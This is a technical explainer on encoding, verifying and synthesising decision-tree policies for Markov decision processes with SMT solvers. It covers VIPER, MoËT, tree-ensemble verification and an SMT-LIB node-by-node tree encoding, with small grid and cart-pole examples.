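# Decision-tree policies and SMT solvers: how trees are encoded, checked and synthesised, and where the method stops scaling

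## Policies, decision trees and what an SMT solver does

A decision-tree policy chooses actions by following a small flowchart. At each step it compares one number with a threshold and branches left or right, until it reaches the action at the end of a branch. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Given a learned tree, a solver can prove that the tree never picks a forbidden action, or find a situation in which it does. A solver can also search for a tree that meets a specification, and can sometimes prove that no tree of a certain size meets it.

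### Markov decision processes, policies and value

Both uses need a precise model of what an agent can do and what may happen next, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set S of states, an initial state s₀, a finite set Act of actions, and a transition function P. For a state s and an action a, P(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state. P is partial because some actions may be unavailable in some states.

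A robot moves on a 3×3 grid with columns x = 0, 1, 2 and rows y = 0, 1, 2. It starts in the bottom-left cell (0, 0) and has to reach an exit at (2, 2), where it then stays. It can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A move into a wall also leaves it in place. This is an MDP with nine states and four actions.

A policy determines which action the agent takes. It may depend on the whole history of the run, and some goals require this, such as winning within a fixed number of rounds. When only the probability of reaching a goal matters, a memoryless policy is enough, which is a function π that assigns one action π(s) to each state s. The toy grid has eight cells besides the exit and four actions in each, so it has 4⁸ = 65,536 memoryless policies, ignoring the action assigned at the exit.

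Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain. In every state s the next state follows the single distribution P(s, π(s)), and the MDP has turned into a Markov chain, a purely random process. This is the chain that the policy induces, and the value of the policy is a number computed from it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, whose method SMPMC joins an SMT solver to a model checker, attach a reward R(s) to each state and define the value as the expected total reward along a run:

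V = E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + R(s₂) + …]

The probability of reaching a goal is another common choice of value. A specification then sets a minimum threshold for the value, or a maximum if lower values are better, as with the number of steps.

One policy for the grid is "go right in columns 0 and 1, go up in column 2". Let v be the average number of steps per successful move. The first attempt takes one step and leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.1, so v = 1 + 0.1v, which gives v = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The exit is four moves away, so the robot reaches it in 4.44 steps on average, and no policy has a lower average. Under the policy "always go right", the robot ends up against the right-hand wall and reaches the exit with probability 0.

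For realistic models, a probabilistic model checker does this arithmetic. Storm, the most relevant one here, computes the value of a fixed policy, as well as the best value over all policies and a policy that attains it. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on *First Orchard*, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their model has around 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. Storm returns that policy as a list with one entry per state, which is too long for people to read in practice.

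### Trees, and how to count them

A tree is one way to shorten the list. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as an assignment of integers to a few named variables (x and y on the grid). Each inner node of the tree tests whether v ≤ b, for one variable v and one integer b, and each leaf holds an action. A state starts at the root, goes left when a test holds and right when it fails, and receives the action at the leaf it reaches. The good policy on the grid needs one test, x ≤ 1, with "right" on the left leaf and "up" on the right leaf.

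A decision tree can be much smaller than the lookup table it replaces. *1-2-3-Go!* (2024) gives an example in which a table with 2k + 3 entries reduces to the single test x > 0, with one action on each side, whatever the value of k. But a tree can also be larger than the table, because thresholds on single variables fit some policies badly. *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which presents a tool that turns controllers into trees, lists a controller with 704 states that fits a tree of size 27, and another with 241 states for which the smallest tree found has size 373.

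The node count N of a tree includes both inner nodes and leaves. Each inner node has exactly two children, and every node except the root is the child of one inner node, so N − 1 is twice the number of inner nodes. The tree therefore has (N − 1)/2 inner nodes and (N + 1)/2 leaves, and N is always odd. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. A complete tree of depth 3 has 7 inner nodes and 8 leaves, for a total of 15 nodes.

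Depth and node count do not determine each other. A tree of depth 3 may have as few as 7 nodes, and a tree with 15 nodes may be a long thin chain of depth 7. This causes real confusion when comparing papers. Heck and colleagues fix N, leaves included. Andriushchenko and colleagues put a bound on depth in their tool dtPAYNT, which searches for the best tree up to that depth, and then report inner nodes only; their tree with "10 inner nodes" for a consensus protocol has 21 nodes by the full count. (They also use the letter N for the set of inner nodes, so even the symbol is no guide.)

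### What an SMT solver decides

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its unknowns makes it true. For example, if a and b can each be true or false, the formula (a or b) and (not a) is satisfiable, because it is true when a is false and b is true. The formula a and (not a) is unsatisfiable, because no assignment makes it true. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a formula with only true-or-false unknowns is satisfiable. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that contain statements from some theory, such as comparisons between integers.

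Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, a description of Microsoft's solver Z3 by its developers, use this small case:

(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0

It is satisfiable, for example by x = 1 and y = −2. Requiring that neither x nor y is negative makes it unsatisfiable. This second result covers infinitely many pairs of integers, which testing could not do. To prove that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, one gives the solver the assumptions together with the negation of the conclusion. If the combination is unsatisfiable, the conclusion holds in every case. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns values for which the conclusion fails. A third outcome, important in practice, is that the solver runs out of time or gives up without establishing whether the conclusion holds.

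The same machinery can find a piece of a tree. Suppose the threshold in the grid tree is an unknown integer c, so that the test reads x ≤ c, and keep "right" on the left leaf and "up" on the right leaf. Asking for "right" in columns 0 and 1 and "up" in column 2 gives the formula

0 ≤ c and 1 ≤ c and 2 > c

and the only solution is c = 1. Asking for "right, up, right" across the three columns gives 0 ≤ c and 1 > c and 2 ≤ c, which is unsatisfiable. No threshold produces that pattern with those leaves, and the solver has proved it.

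Sometimes the unknown is a whole function. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, a page of the Z3 guide, contrasts the symbol +, which always means addition, with an uninterpreted function symbol f, which may mean anything consistent with the constraints on it. The solver assumes only that f gives some output for every input and that equal inputs give equal outputs. That is already enough to derive contradictions. Consider three constraints from Bjørner and colleagues:

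a = f(f(a)), a = f(f(f(a))), a ≠ f(a)

Applying f to both sides of the first constraint gives f(a) = f(f(f(a))). By the second, the right-hand side equals a, so f(a) = a, which contradicts the third. Without the second constraint, the rest are satisfiable by a function that swaps two values. Uninterpreted functions are useful for trees because an unknown tree's behaviour is an unknown function from states to actions. Heck and colleagues use one such function for every node.

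Solvers use conflict-driven clause learning to avoid trying every assignment in turn, which would be impractical. The solver guesses a value for one unknown, works out what follows, and repeats until it has a complete solution or reaches a contradiction. It then traces the contradiction back to the choices responsible and adds a constraint, called a clause, that forbids that combination. In a worked example from the University of Washington's *CDCL*, the solver guesses x₁, x₈ and x₇ in that order and reaches a conflict. The trace shows that x₁ can never be true together with x₄, a consequence of the later guesses. The solver records "not both x₁ and x₄" and returns directly to the first guess, without retrying x₈ separately. Course notes from Aalto University explain that each learned clause follows logically from the original formula, so learning never removes a solution, and that the search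 must end because only finitely many clauses exist. When the formula includes arithmetic, a separate component checks the guesses. If x + y < 0 must hold and the solver has guessed x > 0 and y > 0, this component detects the conflict, and the solver adds a clause forbidding both guesses together. SMPMC uses a probabilistic model checker in the same role.

### Checking, mapping and synthesis

Solvers are used with decision trees for three tasks. In checking, the tree is fixed and the solver searches for a state, or a sequence of states, in which something goes wrong. In mapping, the policy is fixed and the solver searches for a tree that reproduces it. In synthesis, neither is fixed, and the solver searches for a tree representing any policy whose value meets the specification.

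Mapping and synthesis sound close, and the gap between them can be large even on the toy grid. Here is another policy that never wastes a move:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | right | right | exit |
| y = 1 | up | right | up |
| y = 0 | right | up | up |

Every action brings the robot one cell closer to the exit, so the value is again the optimal 4.44 steps. A model checker could return this table instead of the tidy one. But any tree that reproduces all eight entries with thresholds on x and y needs at least six leaves, and so at least 11 nodes, because the entries alternate in the lower-left corner. Synthesis can produce a tree for a different optimal policy, which needs only 3 nodes.

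Published examples show the same effect in full-size models. On some of their models, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal policy that fits a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy that Storm had computed did not fit even depth 5. In the *Orchard* game, Volk and colleagues got a tree with 15 layers by default. They explained that Storm breaks ties between equally good actions arbitrarily, which produces an irregular policy, and that the available tests did not suit the game. Fixing only one of these problems was not enough. When they added tests for which type of fruit has the most pieces left and did not fix the policy in advance, the search found a small tree within a minute. The resulting policy is to pick from the fullest fruit tree.

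Synthesis can also trade a little value for a smaller tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot to an unintended neighbouring cell. The optimal policy reaches the exit in an expected 12.8 steps. Because that policy is unique, a mapping tool must encode it exactly, which requires a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes an expected 13.3 steps. Only synthesis offers this choice, and whoever has to read the tree can decide whether saving half a step is worth two more levels of tests.

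Constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete, as *1-2-3-Go!* notes, so no known method is fast on every instance. Practical mapping tools mostly rely on heuristics that choose a test that separates the actions well, split the states, and repeat until all the states in each leaf share one action. The resulting tree reproduces the policy but may not be the smallest one that does. Synthesis has to search over trees and also establish the value of the policies they produce.

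Checking requires no search over trees, and it is where the tree format helps most. A state reaches a leaf exactly when it satisfies the comparisons on the path to that leaf, one for each inner node. The behaviour of a 15-node tree is therefore a list of eight cases, each of the form "if these comparisons hold, take this action", and every state falls under exactly one of them. For example, the grid tree has only one leaf that names "right", and its condition is x ≤ 1. Adding x = 2 makes that condition unsatisfiable, which proves that the tree never sends the robot right in column 2.

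Neural networks have no such list. Andriushchenko and colleagues call them hard to analyse even after great progress in network verification, and the difficulty comes from the formulas that describe them. In a common design, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. The condition for each pattern is a set of inequalities that may mix all the inputs. A tree with a thousand leaves has a thousand cases, and each comparison in them involves a single feature. A solver can easily check all the cases for a property that concerns one decision at a time, though doing so by hand would be tedious.

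## Checking a tree that has already been learned

Once a tree has been learned, only the state is unknown, so the formula is much simpler than the one for an unknown tree. Each leaf becomes one implication, in which the comparisons on the path to that leaf together imply its action.

### From paths to a formula

The cart-pole is a standard test problem in control. It consists of a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top, and at every step the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, give a tree for it with three leaves. The tests use the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω, both positive towards the right. The output a is −1 for a push to the left and 1 for a push to the right. As a formula, the tree is

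θ ≤ −0.014 ⇒ a = −1

θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201 ⇒ a = −1

θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201 ⇒ a = 1

If the pole leans right and is still rotating to the right, the cart should move right to get back under it. To prove that the tree always does this, we add the negation of the property, θ > 0 ∧ ω > 0 ∧ a = −1, to the formula. The third implication forces a = 1, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds for all real θ and ω. A stricter property, "push right whenever the pole leans right", fails. The solver could return θ = 0.01 and ω = −0.3, where the pole leans right but is already swinging back. Pushing left is reasonable there, so the fault lies in the property. The solver cannot determine whether the tree or the property is wrong, so a person has to examine the counterexample.

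Neither query involves what happens after the action. Most safety properties do, so the formula also needs variables for the next state and constraints for the dynamics. Take the 3×3 grid again, with the tree that goes right if x ≤ 1 and up otherwise, and put a hole in the middle cell (1, 1). Can a single move take the robot from another cell into the hole? Let x′ and y′ be the next position, with all four coordinates between 0 and 2. The formula joins these parts with "and":

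- Tree: (x ≤ 1 ⇒ a = right) and (x > 1 ⇒ a = up)
- Dynamics: (a = right ⇒ y′ = y and (x′ = x or x′ = x + 1)) and (a = up ⇒ x′ = x and (y′ = y or y′ = y + 1))
- Current cell is not the hole: not (x = 1 and y = 1)
- Negated property: x′ = 1 and y′ = 1

The "up" leaf cannot cause a fall, because it applies only when x = 2 and an upward move leaves x unchanged. The "right" leaf can cause one, since x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy all the constraints. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the check fails. Yet a robot that starts at (0, 0) never falls in, because it moves along the bottom row and then up the right-hand column without visiting (0, 1).

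One way to repair the proof is to find an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, excludes the hole and stays true after every move. Here "y = 0 or x = 2" works. If x ≤ 1, the condition gives y = 0, and a move to the right leaves y at 0. If x = 2, a move up leaves x at 2. So no move leads from a state that satisfies the condition to one that violates it, and the solver confirms this with one unsatisfiable query. With an inductive invariant, a one-step query is enough to prove safety for runs of any length, but someone has to find the invariant first.

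The other way is to unroll the run. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) creates one copy of the state variables for each time point from 0 to a bound ℓ, and repeats the tree and the dynamics at every step. The tree's part of the formula grows in proportion to ℓ times the number of paths. A 15-node tree with eight leaves needs only 80 implications for ten steps, but it allows 8¹⁰, or about a billion, sequences of leaves, and the solver has to rule out every sequence that could lead to a violation. Clause learning can rule out huge groups of sequences at once, but it isn't guaranteed to. An unsatisfiable result covers only runs of up to ℓ steps.

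This translation drops probabilities. A move on the grid fails with probability 0.1, but the formula just allows both outcomes. Alamdari and colleagues do the same for a taxi that collects passengers on a 10×10 grid. A collected passenger reappears in a random cell, and the formula leaves the new position unconstrained. The solver can then determine what can happen but not how often, so checking a value threshold requires a probabilistic model checker.

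### VIPER

This line of work on policies goes back to Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They train a neural network by reinforcement learning, use an extraction algorithm called VIPER to train a tree that imitates it, and then check the tree.

The obvious way to imitate a network is to record the states it visits and its actions there, and fit a tree to the record. But the tree makes mistakes, and these take it to states that are not in the record. An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the current tree play in later rounds while the network supplies the correct action for every state the tree visits. The data from all rounds accumulate. VIPER adds a weight for each state s:

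weight(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the network would collect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the total for the network's own choice. The weight is close to zero in states where all actions are about equally good, and large where a wrong action loses the game. In each round, VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights and fits a tree with CART, a standard heuristic learner. It then keeps the best tree from all rounds.

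The weights save a great many nodes. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree reached the perfect score with 769 nodes, and the tree from DAgger needed 7,967. (Imitation has trouble when the tree must be far smaller than this.)

Bastani and colleagues could not prove anything about winning at Atari Pong, because they had no model of its dynamics. They instead built a toy version in which a ball bounces off the side walls and ceiling, and a paddle at the bottom has to keep it in play. Five real numbers describe the state, giving the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The field is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests.

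The proof has to show that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. For this Bastani and colleagues use a set Y₀, the upper half of the field. If every ball that starts in Y₀ comes back to Y₀ within a fixed number of steps, it will keep coming back forever. A trip down and up again takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps, so 40 copies of the tree and the dynamics are enough. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree divides the state space with flat cuts, so the state space splits into regions S₁, …, Sₖ with a fixed linear rule βᵢ in each. The formula for a counterexample is

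for each step t from 1 to 40 and each region i: sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ sₜ = βᵢ · sₜ₋₁

s₀ ∈ Y₀, and none of s₁, …, s₄₀ is in Y₀

(The paper joins the regions with "or", which must be a slip. The state lies in only one region, so the implications for the others are trivially true, and with "or" the constraint would not restrict anything.)

Z3 found a counterexample: if the ball starts close to the edge of the field, the paddle can swing back and forth and fail to catch it. The test games had not revealed this. By examining the counterexample, Bastani and colleagues located a region where the tree took a clearly bad action and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. After either change, Z3 found no further counterexample, and every check took just under 5 seconds. The original network did not have this flaw, but they had no way of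 knowing whether it had others. The repair is a better argument for trees than the running time, because it is hard to imagine anyone fixing a neural network by hand in the same way.

Their cart-pole result is much weaker. The tree has 3 nodes, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps from starting states in which all four variables lie within 0.05 of zero. Without an invariant, the proof does not cover later steps. Ten steps last 0.2 seconds at the 0.02-second control period that Schilling and colleagues use for their cart-pole. The formula also replaces the sines and cosines in the true dynamics with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

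Some useful properties can be checked without a model of the system's dynamics. For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues computed how far a given state can shift before the action changes. This is the distance to the nearest leaf region with a different action, and they found it by solving one small linear program per leaf. The computation took just under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for a network on four of the same five states, at much coarser precision, and returned no result for the fifth within an hour.

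The gap in solving time between trees and networks widens when a formula contains several steps. Alamdari and colleagues encoded their taxi network, which has hidden layers of 200 and 100 units, and Z3 timed out after 20 minutes while searching for a run of length 2. They then replaced the network with five trees of depth 10 that vote on the action, and Z3 found runs of length 6 to 9 in less than half a second each on average. Between 77% and 90% of these were also runs of the network. The method found runs in which the taxi hits the wall or drives in a loop without ever collecting a passenger, neither of which had appeared in numerous simulations.

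Searching a proxy for faults works well because one can replay each fault on the network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, however, the trees have no violation of that length, but the network may still have one. The proof applies to the controller only if the controller is the tree itself.

### MoËT and slanted boundaries

Tests on single features produce box-shaped regions, so a tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, illustrate this with a grid in which the best action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. The tree from VIPER has 9 nodes for a 5×5 grid and 21 for a 10×10 grid. Their own model, a mixture of expert trees, handles every size with a single slanted cut. It consists of several trees, the experts, and a gating function that distributes weight among them. For a state x, the gate computes a linear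 score θᵢ · x for each expert i and converts the scores into weights:

gᵢ(x) = exp(θᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ · x)

In the basic version, the output is the average of all the experts' outputs, using these weights. The weights contain exponentials, for which Z3 has no efficient procedure, and Vasic and colleagues report that encoding them directly gives prohibitively complex formulas. For verification they therefore use a variant in which the expert with the largest weight decides alone. The denominator is the same for every expert and the exponential function is increasing, so the expert with the largest weight also has the largest linear score. The formula needs only comparisons of the form θᵢ · x ≥ θⱼ · x, together with the usual implications for the leaves of each expert, and it describes the variant exactly.

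They checked the cart-pole property with the same ten steps and the same linearised dynamics as Bastani and colleagues, and every model passed. The check took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than their depth did. This makes sense because every step adds a choice among all the experts, and the comparisons that decide it mix all the features, so the solver can no longer treat the regions as boxes.

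### Long runs and nonlinear dynamics

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees, with limits from 2 to 128 leaves, and tried to verify them for 200 steps instead of ten. None passed, and for 20 of them it found concrete runs that fail before step 200. One tree of depth 10 had a near-perfect average score and passed the ten-step check, yet it failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. An evaluation on a thousand episodes would almost certainly have missed these failures. A proof over a short horizon can therefore be correct but provide little information about the policy.

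Raising the bound helps only a little, for theoretical reasons. Schilling and colleagues proved that checking a tree policy over a bounded horizon is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Without a bound it is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Both results hold even if each action has the same effect in every state, because a tree that interacts repeatedly with such a trivial environment can already simulate an arbitrary computation.

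*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares two ways to verify a policy over many steps. The one-shot approach encodes the whole horizon in a single huge SMT formula. The alternative computes a set that contains all the states reachable after a few steps, then uses it as the starting set for the next few. This is often more tractable because each query is small. But the sets are slightly too large and the errors accumulate, so the method can fail to verify a safe policy.

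König and colleagues take the stepwise approach without an SMT solver. They represent the reachable states as boxes and split each box exactly along the borders of the tree's leaves, so that every piece has a single action. Interval arithmetic then gives a new box that contains every possible successor of the piece. A "safe" verdict is a proof for the nonlinear dynamics, with no linearisation, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm because the boxes can include states that the system cannot reach.

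They applied this to cart-pole trees of depth 7 and verified 63.8 steps on average. Retraining the trees on the failures raised the average to at least 92.7. No tree reached 200 steps, and in 40 of 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory first, because the tree keeps cutting the boxes into more pieces. Their other problem was MountainCarContinuous, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. Its state has two variables instead of four. Here they obtained a proof over the full 200 steps, for every starting position, in 53 of 60 runs. (They represented the sets as zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides, because position and velocity are strongly coupled in this problem.)

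All of these checks test the system only at the moments when the controller acts. In an example from Schilling and colleagues, a quadrotor that has to stay inside a corridor can be inside at every control step and still leave briefly in between. Their algorithm computes a set that encloses the whole motion during each control period, before the tree divides the set again. This computation is harder because each period involves a nonlinear differential equation.

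### Sums of many trees

In a single tree, the leaf that an input reaches determines the action. Many learned tree models are ensembles, in which every tree gives each action a score and the action with the highest total is chosen. The action then depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have 16²⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. No input can reach most of these combinations because their comparisons contradict each other, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

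*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) presented the first verification method specifically for such policies. Predicate abstraction groups states by whether a few chosen statements are true or false in them. On the grid with the hole, the statements "y = 0" and "x = 2" divide the nine cells into four groups. The method draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can move from at least one state in the first to at least one state in the second. The hole belongs to the group where both statements are false, and no chain of arrows leads there from the start's group, so the policy is safe. With "x = 2" as the only statement, the start and the hole would fall into the same group, and the method would report a danger that does not exist. It would then add a statement to separate them and try again.

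For each possible arrow, a separate query checks whether the first group contains a state where the ensemble picks the given action and the move leads to the second group. Earlier work on neural policies used an SMT solver for such queries. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which searches by shrinking a box of inputs until it overlaps only one leaf in each tree. Veritas accepts only bounds on single variables, but the queries contain general linear constraints such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues therefore turn each constraint into extra trees that add a large penalty to the queried action's score wherever the constraint fails, so that the ensemble cannot pick the action there.

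Veritas, the specialised solver, was at least ten times faster than both Z3 and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, except on the smallest instances of Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem. The ensembles performed about as well as the neural policies they imitated on most tasks, and were usually much faster to verify. In several cases, verifying the ensemble succeeded, sometimes within seconds, while verifying the network hit the 12-hour limit. However, a proof that an ensemble is safe does not show that the network is safe. In a robot navigation problem, one network could drive the robot into a wall, while the ensembles trained on it were safe, which Jain and colleagues attribute to coincidence.

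*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) returns to working with exact states. Its method stores each set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a true-or-false function. Starting from the initial states, it repeatedly computes all successors under the policy. The policy is unsafe if an unsafe state appears, and safe for runs of any length if no new states appear and none of those reached is unsafe.

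To compute successors, the method needs to know in which states the ensemble picks each action. Working this out for the entire state space usually took far longer than the search itself, often by orders of magnitude. The best variant does it only for the states that the search has just reached. Some of its running times, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, are:

| Problem and type of ensemble | Trees | Depth limit | Symbolic search | Predicate abstraction |
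|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld-6, random forest | 5 | 15 | 8 s | 19 s |
| Blocksworld-6, random forest | 10 | 10 | 12 s | 2,118 s |
| Blocksworld-6, boosted trees | 20 | 8 | 138 s | 3,153 s |
| Blocksworld-8, random forest | 5 | 6 | 10 s | unsolved |
| Blocksworld-8, boosted trees | 30 | 8 | 1,459 s | 12,140 s |
| Blocksworld-8, boosted trees | 20 | 8 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Transport, random forest | 20 | 15 | unsolved | unsolved |

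Five trees of depth 15 were easier to check than twenty of depth 8, which fits what Vasic and colleagues saw with their experts. But the number of trees does not reliably predict the difficulty. Another Blocksworld-6 policy with twenty trees of depth 8 took 8 seconds, compared with 138 for the one in the table. It differs from that one by not receiving action costs as input. Precomputing the actions for all states can also help. It solved the Transport case in the last row, in just under an hour at best.

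The Blocksworld-8 policy has not been proved safe or unsafe. Schubert and Höller could establish only that it has no unsafe run of up to 28 steps. A single tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, and the states for each action are the boxes of the leaves labelled with that action. Computing these states, which dominates the search when the policy is an ensemble, would therefore be trivial. Following the boxes through the dynamics would still take work.

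## Encoding an unknown tree node by node

In mapping and synthesis, the tree itself is unknown. The earlier formula with the unknown threshold c was a small case of this, in which the tree's shape, the feature and both actions were already fixed. SMPMC fixes only the node count N and leaves the rest to the solver.

Heck and colleagues describe the encoding in a short appendix. They were inspired by *Learning Optimal Decision Trees with SAT*, in which Narodytska, Ignatiev and colleagues encode a tree using only true-or-false variables.

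A very small example is enough to show every part of it. There are four states (x, y), where x and y are each 0 or 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. The task is to find trees for these three policies:

| State (x, y) | Act 1 if x = 1 | Act 1 if both are 1 | Act 1 if x differs from y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest trees for them have 3, 5 and 7 nodes.

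### Five unknowns per node

The nodes have numbers from 0 to N − 1, and node 0 is the root. Each node i has five unknowns:

- is_leafᵢ is true if the node is a leaf and false if it is an inner node.
- prop_indexᵢ is the number of the feature that an inner node tests. In the example, 0 stands for x and 1 for y.
- constᵢ is the threshold if the node is an inner node, and the action if it is a leaf.
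- leftᵢ and rightᵢ are the numbers of the node's two children.

This gives 15 unknowns for N = 3 and 75 for N = 15. Every node has all five, because nobody knows in advance which nodes will be leaves. A leaf simply ignores its prop_index, left and right. (Heck and colleagues note that their variables are strictly speaking bit vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of bits, so each has only finitely many values.)

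SMT-LIB is the standard text format for such formulas. It puts every operator in front of its arguments, so x ≥ 1 becomes `(>= x 1)`. The unknowns of node 0 are

```
(declare-const leaf0 Bool)
(declare-const prop0 Int)
(declare-const const0 Int)
(declare-const left0 Int)
(declare-const right0 Int)
```

and the other nodes get the same five lines with their own numbers.

An inner node tests whether its feature is at least const. Heck and colleagues do not specify which child a state goes to when the test holds. Here, a state goes right when the test holds and left when it fails. The opposite choice would work equally well, since swapping left and right at every node turns one version into the other. For integers, x ≥ 1 fails exactly when x ≤ 0 holds, so these trees work like the earlier ones with tests of the form v ≤ b.

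### The structure constraints

So far nothing stops the solver from making every node a leaf, or from giving two nodes the same child. Heck and colleagues name two constraints that enforce a valid structure. One fixes the number of leaves:

number of nodes i with is_leafᵢ = (N + 1)/2

The other requires exactly one parent for every node except the root:

for each j from 1 to N − 1, exactly one inner node i has leftᵢ = j or rightᵢ = j

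For N = 3, the leaf count and the parent constraint for node 1 look like this. The expression `(ite c a b)` means "a if c is true, otherwise b". Here it turns true into 1 and false into 0 so that the solver can count.

```
(assert (= 2 (+ (ite leaf0 1 0) (ite leaf1 1 0) (ite leaf2 1 0))))

(assert (= 1 (+
  (ite (and (not leaf0) (or (= left0 1) (= right0 1))) 1 0)
  (ite (and (not leaf1) (or (= left1 1) (= right1 1))) 1 0)
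  (ite (and (not leaf2) (or (= left2 1) (= right2 1))) 1 0))))
```

The `(not leaf…)` parts are necessary because a leaf still has a left and a right number, and without these parts the leaf could count as the parent of the nodes with those numbers.

With (N + 1)/2 leaves, there are (N − 1)/2 inner nodes, which have N − 1 places for children. Each of the N − 1 nodes other than the root needs at least one place, so every place holds a different node. The two constraints together therefore ensure that no inner node has the root as a child or the same child on both sides, and that every child index is between 1 and N − 1, without separate constraints for these conditions.

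### One function per node

The solver now has to connect the structure to behaviour. For each node i, Heck and colleagues introduce an uninterpreted function fᵢ, which gives the action a state would receive if it started at node i. For a state s, write s[0] for its x and s[1] for its y. Then

- fᵢ(s) = constᵢ if node i is a leaf,
- fᵢ(s) = f_right(s) if node i is an inner node and s[prop_indexᵢ] ≥ constᵢ,
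- fᵢ(s) = f_left(s) if node i is an inner node and s[prop_indexᵢ] < constᵢ,

where f_right and f_left are the functions of the nodes whose numbers are rightᵢ and leftᵢ.

There is a small technical difficulty. The solver does not know rightᵢ yet, and SMT-LIB has no way to write "the function whose number is the value of right0". The formula therefore has to list the possible children. For node 0 and the state (1, 0), with N = 3, one way to write it is

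```
(declare-fun f0 (Int Int) Int)
(declare-fun f1 (Int Int) Int)
(declare-fun f2 (Int Int) Int)

(assert (= (f0 1 0)
  (ite leaf0
    const0
    (ite (>= (ite (= prop0 0) 1 0) const0)
      (ite (= right0 1) (f1 1 0) (f2 1 0))
      (ite (= left0 1)  (f1 1 0) (f2 1 0))))))
```

The inner expression `(ite (= prop0 0) 1 0)` picks the value of the tested feature in this state, where x is 1 and y is 0. The last two lines pick the child. They omit node 0 because the structure constraints already prevent the root from being a child.

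Written this way, the formula needs one such equation for every node and every state. With 15 nodes and 1,000 states, that is 15,000 equations, each with 14 candidate children on each side. It could instead have one equation per node that begins with "for all x and y". Heck and colleagues do not specify which form they use. With separate equations for each state, the values f₀(0, 0), f₀(0, 1) and so on could just as well be ordinary unknowns. The solver assumes only that an uninterpreted function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. This property becomes useful when the agent cannot see the whole state, because two states that look the same to the agent are then the same input, and any tree gives them the same action.

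The last part of the encoding asserts that f₀ is the policy. For "act 1 if x = 1", this takes four lines:

```
(assert (= (f0 0 0) 0))
(assert (= (f0 0 1) 0))
(assert (= (f0 1 0) 1))
(assert (= (f0 1 1) 1))
```

This is a mapping task because the actions on the right are given. For synthesis, the only change to the encoding is that each of these actions becomes another unknown, so the solver finds the policy and its tree together. A probabilistic model checker tests whether the policy's value is high enough.

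Even without that test, the tree constraints rule out most policies. On the 3×3 grid from earlier, only 52 of the 65,536 memoryless policies fit a tree with three nodes. Four of these always take the same action. The other 48 split the grid at one of four places (x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 1 or y ≥ 2) and assign a different action to each side, which can be done in 12 ways. Two of the 52 reach the exit in the optimal average of 4.44 steps, and the solver needs to find only one of them.

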